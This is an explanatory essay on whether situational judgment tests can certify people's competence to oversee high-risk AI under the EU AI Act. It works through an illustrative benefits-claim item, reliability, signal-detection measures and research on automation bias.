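# Situational judgment tests as a measure of people's ability to oversee AI

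## Human oversight of AI and the situational judgment test

A situational judgment test (SJT) describes a problem that might come up at work, offers several ways to handle it, and scores people on which one they pick. Employers have long used these tests to choose among applicants, mostly for managerial jobs and jobs that largely involve dealing with other people. In human oversight of AI, a person, the overseer, watches what an AI system produces and corrects, overrules or stops the system when it goes wrong.

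European law will soon require many organisations to assign competent people to oversee AI, but it does not specify how to establish their competence. A short test on paper or on a screen, such as a situational judgment test, is an obvious candidate because it is cheap to give and easy to score, though it is much less clear that passing would show a person can do the job.

### What European law requires

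The law is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, it sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, from banned practices down to systems of minimal or no risk. The rules on human oversight apply to the second-highest level, "high-risk" systems, which can seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights. Examples include credit scoring and software that sorts job applications. The Commission reasons that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, so they cannot easily tell whether it treated somebody unfairly, for instance in an application for a public benefit.

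Public benefits make a good running example because the European Commission has been specific about them. One high-risk system in the Commission's list of cases, *Essential Services*, works out whether a person qualifies for unemployment benefit, for how long and for how much, and then makes a recommendation to a case handler. A tool that only summarises medical reports, for a case handler who must still review the relevant information in them, falls under an exception for narrow procedural tasks. The case handler's presence does not exempt the first system. The Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026, discussed in the law blog Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), likewise state that putting a person in the loop does not change whether a system counts as high-risk.

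Article 14 places a duty on providers, the companies that develop a system and put it on the market. They must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, and they must deliver it in a state that enables overseers to do five things, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives in full:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so as to detect and address anomalies and unexpected performance;
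- remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in a particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in the system's operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no standard for human performance. A provider can satisfy it by supplying a system that a suitable person could oversee. The clause on automation bias covers only awareness, and a person can be aware of the bias and still approve whatever the system proposes.

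The second paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, broadly the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give those people the support they need. The third paragraph leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for this. Neither paragraph defines competence or names an examination, qualification or score. Recital 91 of the preamble, in the Council of the European Union's text of the Act, includes "an adequate level of AI literacy" in competence but does not define "adequate".

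IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, reports that deployers' teams tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that this proves competent oversight. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), defining clear standards for "effective" oversight remains a challenge. Official guidance may help. The amended Article 96 directs the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, among others, and EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a notice on a Cypriot website, listed guidelines on deployers' obligations among the Commission's plans for 2026.

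### Later dates and a softer literacy duty

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in benefits, hiring and credit scoring, which are listed in Annex III of the Act. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under Annex I because they are regulated products or safety components of them. The legislators said they postponed the articles because technical standards were late and there were delays in setting up national authorities.

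A benefits office has until 2 August 2030, the final deadline for systems intended for public authorities, if its tool was on the market or in service before the new date and the tool's design does not change significantly afterwards. Two neighbouring offices could therefore have different obligations for more than two years, depending on when each office's tool first came into service.

The same law rewrote Article 4, on AI literacy. The original version had applied since February 2025 and required providers and deployers to ensure a "sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. It required no exams or certifications, according to the law firm CMS's *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act*. Under the new text, providers and deployers must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific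 level. The legislators had concluded that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and was most burdensome for small ones.

For most employees, then, no one has to show that the person reached a given level. However, the amendment did not change the wording on the competence of people who oversee high-risk systems, as shown in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. From December 2027, a deployer will still have to be able to defend its choice of a particular overseer, and some sign of what that person can do will be stronger evidence than a training course that everybody attended.

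### How a situational judgment test is built

The history section of the scholarly overview *Situational Judgment Tests* opens with military selection in the Second World War. The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, also link situational judgment tests to psychological tests of practical intelligence and tacit knowledge, the know-how people pick up on the job without being taught. They note that the items in the two kinds of test look much alike.

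The modern use of SJTs in hiring owes much to a 1990 article by Stephan Motowidlo, Marvin Dunnette and Gary Carter, "An Alternative Selection Procedure: The Low-Fidelity Simulation". They wrote descriptions of work situations for people applying to become entry-level managers in the telecommunications industry, with five possible responses to each, and asked the applicants which response they would be most likely to make and which least likely. Fidelity means closeness to the real task. An SJT has little of it compared with a flight simulator because applicants only indicate how they would handle a situation, rather than performing the task in a simulated workplace, as the US Office of Personnel Management explains in *Situational Judgment Tests*. Motowidlo, Dunnette and Carter proposed that such an inexpensive simulation might be good enough for selection.

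Test developers usually begin by collecting critical incidents. They ask people who know the job to describe specific occasions when someone handled a difficult situation notably well or badly, including what led up to it, what the person did and what happened as a result. General opinions about good practice are less useful because everyone agrees with them. For a test of AI oversight, a case officer might recall when the AI tool mixed up two claimants with the same surname, and how a colleague spotted the mistake.

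Writers then shorten the incident to a scenario of about a paragraph, keeping whatever made it hard at the time. They collect possible responses, often by asking people with varying amounts of experience what they would do, and edit these into four or five options. Each option has to appeal to some test takers, because nobody picks a plainly foolish one and it therefore doesn't help tell them apart.

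The scoring key determines which responses earn credit. Most work problems have no established correct answer, so developers base the key on a panel of experts' judgments of the options. When the experts disagree widely, developers tend to rewrite or drop the item. An SJT score therefore measures how closely a test-taker agrees with a particular group of experts, and it can be no better than their judgment.

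Answers can also depend on how the question is worded. Under a knowledge instruction, people say what they should do or which response is best. Under a behaviour instruction, they say what they would do. An officer may know that an odd recommendation should be checked but admit that they would not check it at the end of a long week, and so answer differently under the two instructions. Psychologists disagree about what either kind of answer measures.

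Test-takers may choose the best option, choose both the best and the worst, or rate every option on a scale. They may also write their own answer, which removes the hints in a printed list but requires raters to mark each answer. In most tests, everyone answers the same questions in the same order. OPM also describes a branching format, in which each answer determines the next scenario. For example, an officer who signed a wrongful refusal might next face the claimant's appeal.

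According to OPM, an SJT is generally cheaper to develop than a high-fidelity exercise and requires no special expertise to administer. OPM lists the skills the tests measure as conflict management, interpersonal skills, problem solving, negotiation, teamwork and cultural awareness. Problem solving is the closest of these to checking a machine's output against a file, and the others are about dealing with people. An SJT for AI overseers would therefore measure somewhat different skills from those on which the format built its reputation.

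### The benefits item

The following item is an invention for illustration, and so are the expert ratings that go with it.

> You decide claims for unemployment benefit. An AI tool reads each file and recommends an outcome with a short reason, and you sign the final decision. In past checks, nearly all of the tool's recommendations were correct. It is late on Friday afternoon, you have nine claims left, and your team is behind on its weekly target.
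>
> The tool recommends refusing Ms Novak's claim because she "left her last job voluntarily". The file contains a letter from her employer confirming that it closed the site and abolished her post, and her own statement agrees. No document mentions a resignation, and she meets every other condition for the benefit.
>
> What should you do?
>
> A. Sign the refusal, since the tool is rarely wrong and Ms Novak can appeal if she disagrees.
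>
> B. Approve the claim, record why you overrode the tool, and report the mismatch to the team that runs it.
>
> C. Approve the claim and go on to the next file, since the decision is now correct.
>
> D. Put the claim on hold and write to Ms Novak, asking her to prove that she did not resign.

Suppose twelve experienced case officers rate each option from 1 (very poor) to 7 (very good), and the developers turn the average ratings into points.

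| Option | Panel's average rating | Points | Panel's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 6.6 | 3 | Ms Novak gets the right decision, and the people who run the tool learn of a fault that may affect other claims. |
| C | 4.3 | 2 | Ms Novak gets the right decision, but the fault goes unreported. |
| D | 2.7 | 1 | The officer avoids a wrongful refusal but delays the money and makes Ms Novak disprove a claim that has no support. |
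| A | 1.2 | 0 | The officer refuses a valid claim against the evidence in the file. |

The item has a knowledge instruction. Changing "should" to "would" in the question gives the item a behaviour instruction instead, and the scoring key can stay the same.

If test-takers rate all four options, the score can be the average distance between their ratings and the panel's, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives A a 2, B a 7, C a 6 and D a 3 is off by 0.8, 0.4, 1.7 and 0.3, an average of 0.8. Someone who avoids the ends of the scale and gives every option a 4 is off by an average of 1.75. Part of that 1.75 could come from a habit of avoiding extreme ratings rather than from poor judgment, so some developers first rescale each person's ratings to a common average and spread.

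The scoring key is debatable. Option B deserves its third point only if the office has a team that receives such reports and acts on them. A panel in another agency might score B and C closer together, or might prefer a quick phone call to the employer, which none of the options includes.

A larger limitation is that the scenario places the tool's reason next to the letter that contradicts it, then states that no document mentions a resignation. In a real case, the letter might be one of thirty scanned pages, and the officer would have to think of looking for it. The item therefore tests what a person does about a discrepancy, but not whether they would find it. A developer could attach the whole file and delete the statement about the resignation, but the test would then be longer and harder to write and score.

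### Correlation, reliability and validity

Three ideas from the theory of testing are necessary for judging any of the evidence on SJTs.

Correlation describes how closely two measures go together across a group of people. To calculate it, one expresses each person's two results as distances above or below the group average, in units of the group's standard deviation (its typical spread), multiplies the two distances, and averages the products over everyone. The result, r, ranges from −1 to +1. At 0 there is no straight-line relationship, and at +1 one measure predicts the other exactly. When one measure is a test score and the other is the performance the score is supposed to predict, which psychologists call the criterion, r is the test's validity coefficient.

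How useful these correlations are depends on what the test is for. Suppose 200 benefits officers take it, and that test scores and job performance both follow a bell curve. If r is 0, 50 of the 100 officers in the top half on the test will also be in the top half at work. If r is 0.3, about 60 will be, and if r is 0.5, about 67. An employer with many applicants can benefit from getting 60 instead of 50, but the test gives very little assurance about any one officer.

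Correlation also depends only on people's order and relative spacing, not on their absolute level. If every officer in the agency caught half as many errors as before, r would stay the same. A test can therefore have a high validity coefficient even when the best scorers miss most of the errors they should catch. This matters little if a firm only wants to pick the better half of its applicants, but it matters a great deal if the test is used to certify that someone is good enough.

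Reliability is how far people would keep the same standing if they took an equivalent test on another day, or if another rater marked their written answers. It usually ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher for longer tests. We learn almost nothing about a person from a single item like Ms Novak's claim, because a lucky guess or a moment's inattention can decide the answer. If the answers to any two items correlate at only 0.1, a test of 20 such items has a reliability of about 0.69 and one of 40 items about 0.82.

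The rest of the variation in scores is error, which moves some people across a pass mark. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points and a reliability of 0.75, a person's score typically differs from their long-run average by about 5 points. An officer whose long-run average is 58 would reach a pass mark of 60 on roughly one attempt in three.

Unreliability also lowers correlations. The observed correlation equals the correlation between the underlying qualities multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. With an underlying correlation of 0.5, a test reliability of 0.7 and a criterion reliability of 0.6, the observed correlation would be about 0.32. Many studies therefore also report a "corrected" coefficient, which estimates the correlation under perfectly reliable measurement. The corrected figure is useful for theory, but the uncorrected one applies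 when an agency uses a real test.

A stated use of a score is valid to the degree that evidence and argument support it, so people misuse the idea when they speak, as they often do, of "a valid test". The benefits item might serve well as a prompt for discussion in a training course, where the score has no consequences and a disputed key is an advantage. Using it to rank applicants would require evidence that higher scorers later do the job better. OPM says that SJTs in general have support for this second use because their scenarios closely resemble the tasks of the job (content validity) and their scores relate moderately to performance (criterion-related validity).

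Certifying an overseer under Article 26 is a third use, and it needs its own evidence. The certificate would imply that an officer who scores above the mark will notice most of the recommendations that the file does not support and intervene, even with a full queue and a tool that is nearly always right. Evidence about content would have to show that the scenarios cover the ways such tools fail, including failures that nobody points out to the officer. For evidence about the criterion, an agency would have to test its officers, keep the scores from their managers, and then count how many of the tool's errors each officer let through.

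## What the competence to oversee AI consists of

The AI Act does not define the competence of overseers, and *Warning people about the risk of AI error* finds the same gap in current legislation more broadly. Test developers need a definition to know what a high score should mean. Oversight competence is the ability to tell unreliable AI output from reliable output, decide how to respond, and act on that decision.

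In Ms Novak's case, an officer first has to notice that the employer's letter contradicts the tool's reason. The officer then has to choose whether to approve the claim, hold it or ask for help, and finally enter the override and send the report. An officer can fail at any one of these steps while being able to do the others. Some officers would see the letter and assume that the tool had information they lacked. Others would decide to report the fault but never do it.

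### Three levels of effective oversight

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

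Their framework describes a loop in which overseers monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene, and monitor again. To monitor well, the overseer needs to have the relevant information available, notice it, and interpret it correctly. The benefits office controls whether the information is available, since somebody has to scan the employer's letter into the file. Noticing and interpreting it fall mainly to the officer, who has to read as far as the letter and then realise that losing a job because the post was abolished is not the same as resigning.

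Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three levels of effectiveness, each more demanding than the last. Handover means taking over when the system fails or reaches its limits. If the benefits tool crashes, the officer decides the claims by hand. The officer needs to know how to decide claims and where each one stands, but the failure is obvious. Error detection means finding bad outputs that look like all the others and deciding whether to override them. Synergy means rejecting wrong outputs and trusting right ones consistently enough that the person and the AI together outperform either alone.

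Synergy, meaning that a person and an AI together do better than either would alone, would be a harsh standard for a certificate. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that people working with AI outperformed people working alone by about 0.64 standard deviations, but on average did worse than the better of the two working alone. Working conditions may explain some of the shortfall. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the same literature, tentatively reports higher synergy in studies that told participants how their decisions had turned out. Even an able benefits officer gets no such feedback if they never hear the results of appeals.

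Error detection matches Article 14 most closely, because the article covers detecting anomalies and disregarding or overriding outputs. It is also the natural thing to test, provided the test counts needless objections as well as caught errors.

### What the person brings and what the job supplies

A capable overseer can still fail if the job is badly arranged. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that four conditions are each necessary, and together sufficient, for an overseer to be effective: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is a real ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including which risks are present and which action would reduce them. Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action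 and carry it out. Fitting intentions are those that suit the role, above all the intention to prevent harm.

Sterz and colleagues adopt an account on which a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. They deliberately leave competence out of the definition. A competent person is more likely to gain and keep epistemic access and self-control, and to use causal power well, but competence cannot guarantee any of the four conditions. Each condition depends partly on the person and partly on the job, as the table below shows for the benefits office.

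| Condition | The officer's part | The office's part |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Knowing how to override a recommendation and whom to alert | An override that works, and a team that acts on reports |
| Epistemic access | Knowing the benefit rules and the tool's typical faults, and reading the file | Complete files, an intelligible reason for each recommendation, enough time |
| Self-control | Staying attentive and carrying out decisions | A bearable workload and work that is not hopelessly monotonous |
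| Fitting intentions | Wanting claimants to get the right decision | Targets that do not reward signing whatever the tool proposes |

Sterz and colleagues list sixteen examples of factors that help or hinder oversight, ten of which concern the technical design or the working environment. The other six concern the individual, and two of these, exhaustion and motivation, can change within a week. Some factors can both help and hinder oversight. Making officers answerable for their decisions may make them more attentive, but if they must file a report after every override, they may let a doubtful recommendation stand for fear of having no good explanation. In the benefits item, the expert panel gave its highest rating to recording the reason for the override, which a badly designed reporting duty would discourage at work.

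A test in a quiet room can therefore measure the officer's column at most, and only as it stands on that day.

### Sensitivity and response bias

The number of errors a person catches is a poor measure of detection, because anyone can catch more by objecting more often. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using signal detection theory instead. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well a person tells wrong outputs from right ones, from response bias, which is how readily the person objects given the same evidence.

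The idea is that every output arouses some degree of suspicion in the overseer, who objects when it passes a threshold. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but some correct outputs look more suspicious than some wrong ones. Sensitivity is the difference between the average suspicion aroused by wrong outputs and by correct ones, measured in standard deviations. Response bias is how far above or below the midpoint between those averages the threshold lies.

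Two observable rates are enough to estimate both. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs to which the overseer objects, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of right outputs to which the overseer objects. The function z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve below which that proportion lies, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.95) is about 1.64. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formulas:

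d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A d' of 0 means the person objects to right and wrong outputs equally often. A negative c means the person objects readily, and a positive c means the person is reluctant to object. In this simple form, the formulas assume that suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for right and wrong outputs.

Suppose two overseers each review the same 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong.

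| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught, out of 20 | 16 | 19 |
| Right outputs objected to, out of 980 | 196 | 490 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 95% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 50% |
| Sensitivity, d' | 1.68 | 1.64 |
| Response bias, c | 0 | −0.82 |

An employer who looked only at caught errors would prefer B, even though B's discrimination is no better than A's and B raises 294 more false alarms to catch three more errors. If A lowered the threshold enough to catch 19 errors as well, A would raise about 475 false alarms, slightly fewer than B. A person would need a d' of about 2.5 to catch 19 errors while raising only 196 false alarms.

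Whether B objects too readily depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. If a needless check takes 15 minutes, B spends about 24 extra hours for each extra error caught. An agency might accept that where a wrong decision makes a family lose its home, but not where it delays a small payment by a week. The right threshold is therefore partly a policy choice, which an agency should make and explain to its overseers. Poor sensitivity is harder to fix, because telling overseers to object more or less often won't improve it.

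The example also shows why deciding should be considered separately from detection. Only about one in 13 of A's objections concerns a real error. If A reversed every output A objected to, the office would make 200 wrong decisions (the 196 false alarms and the four errors that A missed), compared with 20 if nobody checked the tool. An objection therefore has to lead to a closer check, and the overseer has to judge what kind of check the case needs. Situational judgment tests are better suited to measuring this judgment than to measuring detection.

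Twenty errors are too few to measure anyone precisely. With A's results, the 95% confidence interval for d' runs from about 1.1 to 2.3, wide enough that a large difference between two people could go undetected. This is one reason to place known errors among the outputs, which a later section discusses.

Benk and Miller's experiment suggests that response bias depends partly on the AI system, and that changing what the screen shows can change a person's threshold without changing their ability. They asked 290 people in the UK to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked without AI, and others had various kinds of help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Participants who saw recommendations needed less evidence before saying the theme was present, and their c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people who worked alone. Sensitivity did not differ significantly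 between the groups. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their thresholds were no different. The experiment bears only indirectly on professional oversight, because the participants were laypeople and c measured their readiness to see a theme, not their readiness to object to the AI.

### Literacy, trust, skill and authority

Several qualities are easy to confuse with oversight competence, and some are much easier to measure. AI literacy is knowledge of how AI systems work, what they can do and where they go wrong. It should help an overseer, but *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) found no significant correlation between students' AI literacy and how often they followed a chatbot's wrong suggestions. The study could easily have missed a modest link between the two, since even a correlation of −0.27 fell just short of significance. Several of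 the measures taken beforehand did correlate with appropriate reliance.

Trust is an attitude towards a system, whereas reliance is what people do with its output. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that the two may not match: people may have to use a system they distrust, or may trust one merely because it agrees with them. The students who trusted the chatbot more at the end had followed more of its wrong suggestions (r = 0.44). High reported trust may therefore be a warning sign, but low trust doesn't prove competence, since overseer B might also report it.

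Skill in the underlying task matters more. An officer who does not know the rules on unemployment benefit will miss some errors, however vigilant they are. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay participants on decisions about tutoring. Expertise helped, but tutors still followed or shared the AI's mistake in 66% of the cases where a bare AI label was wrong, against 76% for lay participants.

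A Greek experiment isolates the problem better. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 teachers to review a student's exercise that already carried a grade of 5 out of 10. The page stated which of the exercise's five parts were correct, so teachers could work out the fair grade by counting. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and others read that an AI system had. When four parts were correct and the fair grade was 8, teachers who believed a colleague had graded the work missed the fair grade by about 1.4 points on average. The gap was 22% larger among those who believed an AI had graded it. When the fair grade was 2, the label made no significant difference. Since the exercises were otherwise the same, a lack of grading skill cannot explain the effect of the label. Deference was strongest among younger, highly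 educated and technically confident teachers, whom a school might well pick to supervise its software.

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) used 667 people's answers to benchmark questions to estimate each person's ability to solve problems alone and with an AI, adjusting for question difficulty. They found that the two abilities were distinct. Skill at understanding other people's perspectives predicted success with the AI but not success alone.

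Authority is different again, because an employer grants it. Gaube and colleagues include it in "oversight capability", together with skill, willingness and awareness of the situation, which makes sense for explaining whether oversight will work. For testing, it is better to keep authority separate from competence, as Article 26 does by naming both. A manager can grant or withdraw the right to override the tool without changing the officer's ability.

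### Measures of appropriate reliance

Research on AI-assisted decisions calls much of this competence "appropriate reliance", which means accepting AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure it and found little agreement on how to do so. The most common measure, used in 16 of the studies, was the accuracy of the final decision. Eight studies recorded how often people agreed with the AI, and eight recorded how often they changed their minds after seeing its advice.

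None of these figures measures whether people can tell good advice from bad. In the example of the 1,000 outputs, an officer who signed everything would make the right decision 98% of the time. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that accuracy can improve either because people accept correct advice more often or because they spot more of the incorrect advice. They asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that combined an assessment based on photographs with one based on the car's specifications. Seeing the separate assessments made people more compliant but no better at finding errors. Participants who could see that the two assessments agreed followed the AI more often, although the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed.

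Two measures that Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023 come closer to measuring the competence. The overseer first decides alone, then sees the AI's advice and makes a final decision. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which the person kept the right answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) expresses both as ratios of counts, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that each would ideally equal 1.

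Suppose an officer decides 100 claims in this way and the tool is wrong about ten of them.

| Officer's first decision | Tool's recommendation | Claims | Final decision | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 72 | Any | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | 18 | Right in 12 | RAIR = 12/18 = 0.67 |
| Right | Wrong | 8 | Right in 6 | RSR = 6/8 = 0.75 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | Any | Not counted |

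Reporting the two together is important because someone who never changes a first decision has an RSR of 1 and a RAIR of 0, and someone who always defers to the tool has the reverse.

RAIR and RSR have some drawbacks for certifying overseers. They leave out the two claims where the officer and the tool were both wrong at first, although an overseer should catch such errors, perhaps on a second look prompted by the tool's odd reasoning. RSR is also calculated from only eight claims, so a single lapse changes it by more than 12 percentage points. And both measures require officers to decide first without the AI, as participants did in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. But a benefits officer normally sees the recommendation at the start. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people may judge an output better if they have already made up their own minds. If so, officers who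 never work that way would do better on the test than in their jobs. Sensitivity and response bias need no first decision and count every error, so they suit ordinary review better, while RAIR and RSR are more informative where officers do decide first.

### Four hard cases

A reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error and so get a perfect score on a simple count of errors caught. But the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are both 100%, so the rejections give no information about which outputs are wrong. (The formula for d' breaks down at exactly 100%, so analysts usually adjust both rates slightly downward, which here gives a d' of 0.) The reviewer therefore lacks the competence as defined. The Act's own emphasis is less clear. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, observe that the Act names only the bias towards following AI, and that providers may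 therefore have an incentive to encourage too many corrections. The deployer would then bear the consequences of the extra mistakes, and some of the people affected would have correct decisions overturned.

Suppose an expert recognises a failure at once but has no stop button. Sterz and colleagues would call this person's oversight ineffective, as they would if the button did nothing or the organisation ignored every objection by default. The expert's ability is still intact, so "doing it" in the definition has to mean that the person would carry out the intervention if the job provided the means. This expert could hold an accurate certificate of competence while the organisation had no effective oversight, so a deployer cannot satisfy Article 26 with certificates alone.

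It is harder to judge an overseer's competence when the AI is almost always right. If a benefits tool makes one mistake in 1,000 claims and an officer handles 40 claims a week, the officer will get a claim with an error about twice a year. Careful and careless officers will have nearly identical records for months. Sterz and colleagues add that it is rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere when a system works reliably, and that this can develop into what psychologists call learned carelessness. They also argue that if a job is so dull that a normal person cannot stay attentive, oversight fails because the person lacks self-control. It seems wrong to call an officer incompetent for being normal, but it would be just as misleading to certify that the officer can catch rare errors based on a test in which every third output was wrong. A claim that an officer is competent therefore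 has to specify the kind of file, workload and error rate it applies to. A later section covers the experiments on rare errors and automation bias.

Fairness poses another difficulty. Hits and false alarms can be counted only if somebody knows which outputs are wrong, and that can be unclear when the question is whether an output is fair. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example from Langer and colleagues in which a provider of hiring software promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest rate. The software then picks three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the provider's rule, but picking one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer might reasonably decide that the difference is not evidence of unfairness. European non-discrimination law gives no numerical answer either, because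 it has relied more on context and judges' intuition than on statistics.

Langer and colleagues conclude that anyone who applies signal detection to unfairness must first choose a standard of fairness. An overseer's d' then measures how well they apply that standard, and it would change if the standard did. Scores on a situational judgment test also depend on a standard, because the scoring key records what a panel of experts thought. Test developers could score only the cases that the law has settled and keep the disputed ones for discussion. They would also have to consider what an overseer can see. Selection rates appear only across many applicants, so someone who reviews one application at a time may be unable to notice the pattern. Gaube and colleagues separate the oversight of single outputs from the oversight of a system's behaviour over weeks, which may call for a different person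 with different skills.

### Whether the competence is stable

A certificate is given to a person and would normally outlast the tool they were tested on. It is of little use unless people who are good at catching one system's errors are also good at catching the next one's.

Some evidence suggests that people differ consistently in how often they follow wrong AI advice. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), each person's rate remained stable throughout the study, although all the participants were equally expert. But they did only one kind of task in one session, so the stability may reflect a temporary habit. Scores on the personality questionnaires in the study correlated only marginally with over-reliance.

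Other attempts to identify such people in advance have also had little success. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that people's reliance on advice from generative AI was largely unrelated to their attitudes towards it, their habits of using it, or their age, gender, education and employment. It suggests that reliance may depend on how people assess the advice at that moment. The student study similarly proposed that overreliance develops during the interaction. These results are evidence against choosing overseers by questionnaire, but they do not show that the competence is unstable. People could have a lasting ability to detect errors that is unrelated to what they report about themselves, and a test that samples their behaviour might find it.

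The best statistical evidence for a lasting trait comes from Riedl and Weidmann's data. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), a model with separate abilities for working alone and working with AI predicted people's answers better than a model with a single ability, by a margin about five times its standard error. However, the ability to work with AI here means getting more right answers with an AI's help. Someone might be excellent at getting good answers from a chatbot and still approve a wrong answer they hadn't asked for.

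Benk and Miller's results give reason to expect limited stability across tasks and tools. Sensitivity rose with knowledge of the task, so an officer who is good at checking benefits claims may be mediocre at checking medical reports. The threshold moved with the interface design, so it could shift whenever the office updates its software. For now, a score from benefits claims and one tool is mainly evidence about that work and that tool.

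Researchers could settle this by giving the same overseers two kinds of files and two tools with different faults, repeating the exercise some months later, and correlating the results. They would need far more than 20 errors per person, because if sensitivity were measured as imprecisely as it was for overseer A, the correlations would be low even if the underlying ability never changed.

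## What situational judgment scores measure

An officer who picks option B for Ms Novak's claim (approve it, record the reason and report the fault) gets three points, whatever led them to choose it. They may know how this office deals with faults in its tool, or only that recording and reporting problems is good practice in most jobs. They may be conscientious, or bright enough to work out which answer would score highest. Or they may have read the scenario closely and seen that the evidence contradicts the recommendation. Only this last explanation has much to do with detecting errors.

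A situational judgment test (SJT) is a method, like an interview, and the National Research Council's *Situations and Situational Judgment Tests* (2015) stresses that it can be used to measure many different constructs (the attributes a test is meant to capture). Developers often did not choose a construct, because early on they mostly wanted tests that predicted performance and left open why the tests predicted it. *The importance of situation evaluation and the ability to identify criteria* (Wang, Oostrom and Schollaert, 2023) repeats another team's verdict that the evidence on what SJTs measure is a "hot mess".

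### Knowledge, personality and ability

The traditional view is that an SJT is a simulation in which people imagine themselves in the situation, weigh its details and respond as they would at work. On this view, the score reflects their knowledge of the job and their judgment of the particular case.

Filip Lievens and Stephan Motowidlo challenged this view in 2016. They proposed that SJTs measure general domain knowledge, according to DFG's *Taking the Situation in Situational Judgment Tests Seriously*, the final report of a German research project. This is knowledge of which kinds of action tend to work, and people learn much of it at home, at school and in earlier jobs. On this account, an officer who knows nothing about benefits can still choose B by knowing that admitting problems usually works better than hiding them.

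The theory also explains why SJT scores correlate with personality. Olaru, Burrus and colleagues (2019) write in *Situational Judgment Tests as a method for measuring personality* that people who are high in a trait also tend to know when acting on it is useful. A dependable person is more likely to know that dependable behaviour is useful, and so gives it a high rating. The test would then measure a belief about dependability, which is related to being dependable but different from it.

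A 2007 meta-analysis by Michael McDaniel and colleagues found that the pattern of correlations depends on the instruction. The National Research Council gives these figures:

| Instruction | Correlation with cognitive ability | Correlation with personality traits |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge ("What should you do?") | 0.32 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Behaviour ("What would you do?") | 0.17 | 0.30 to 0.33 |

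The traits in the second row are agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability. The benefits item, with its "should", would probably lean towards ability, and changing one word might tilt it towards personality. Part of the contrast may come from content, however, because developers of personality-related tests tend to choose the behaviour instruction. (The instruction also affects how easily people can fake their answers, which a later section covers.)

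None of these correlations is large. Even at a correlation of 0.33, two measures share only about 11% of their variation (0.33 squared). Some of the rest is measurement error. The National Research Council cites an average internal consistency of 0.46 across 56 coefficients, which means that answers to different items in the same SJT are often only weakly related. The remaining variation could reflect knowledge or judgment of the situation, but the correlations can't be used to distinguish between them.

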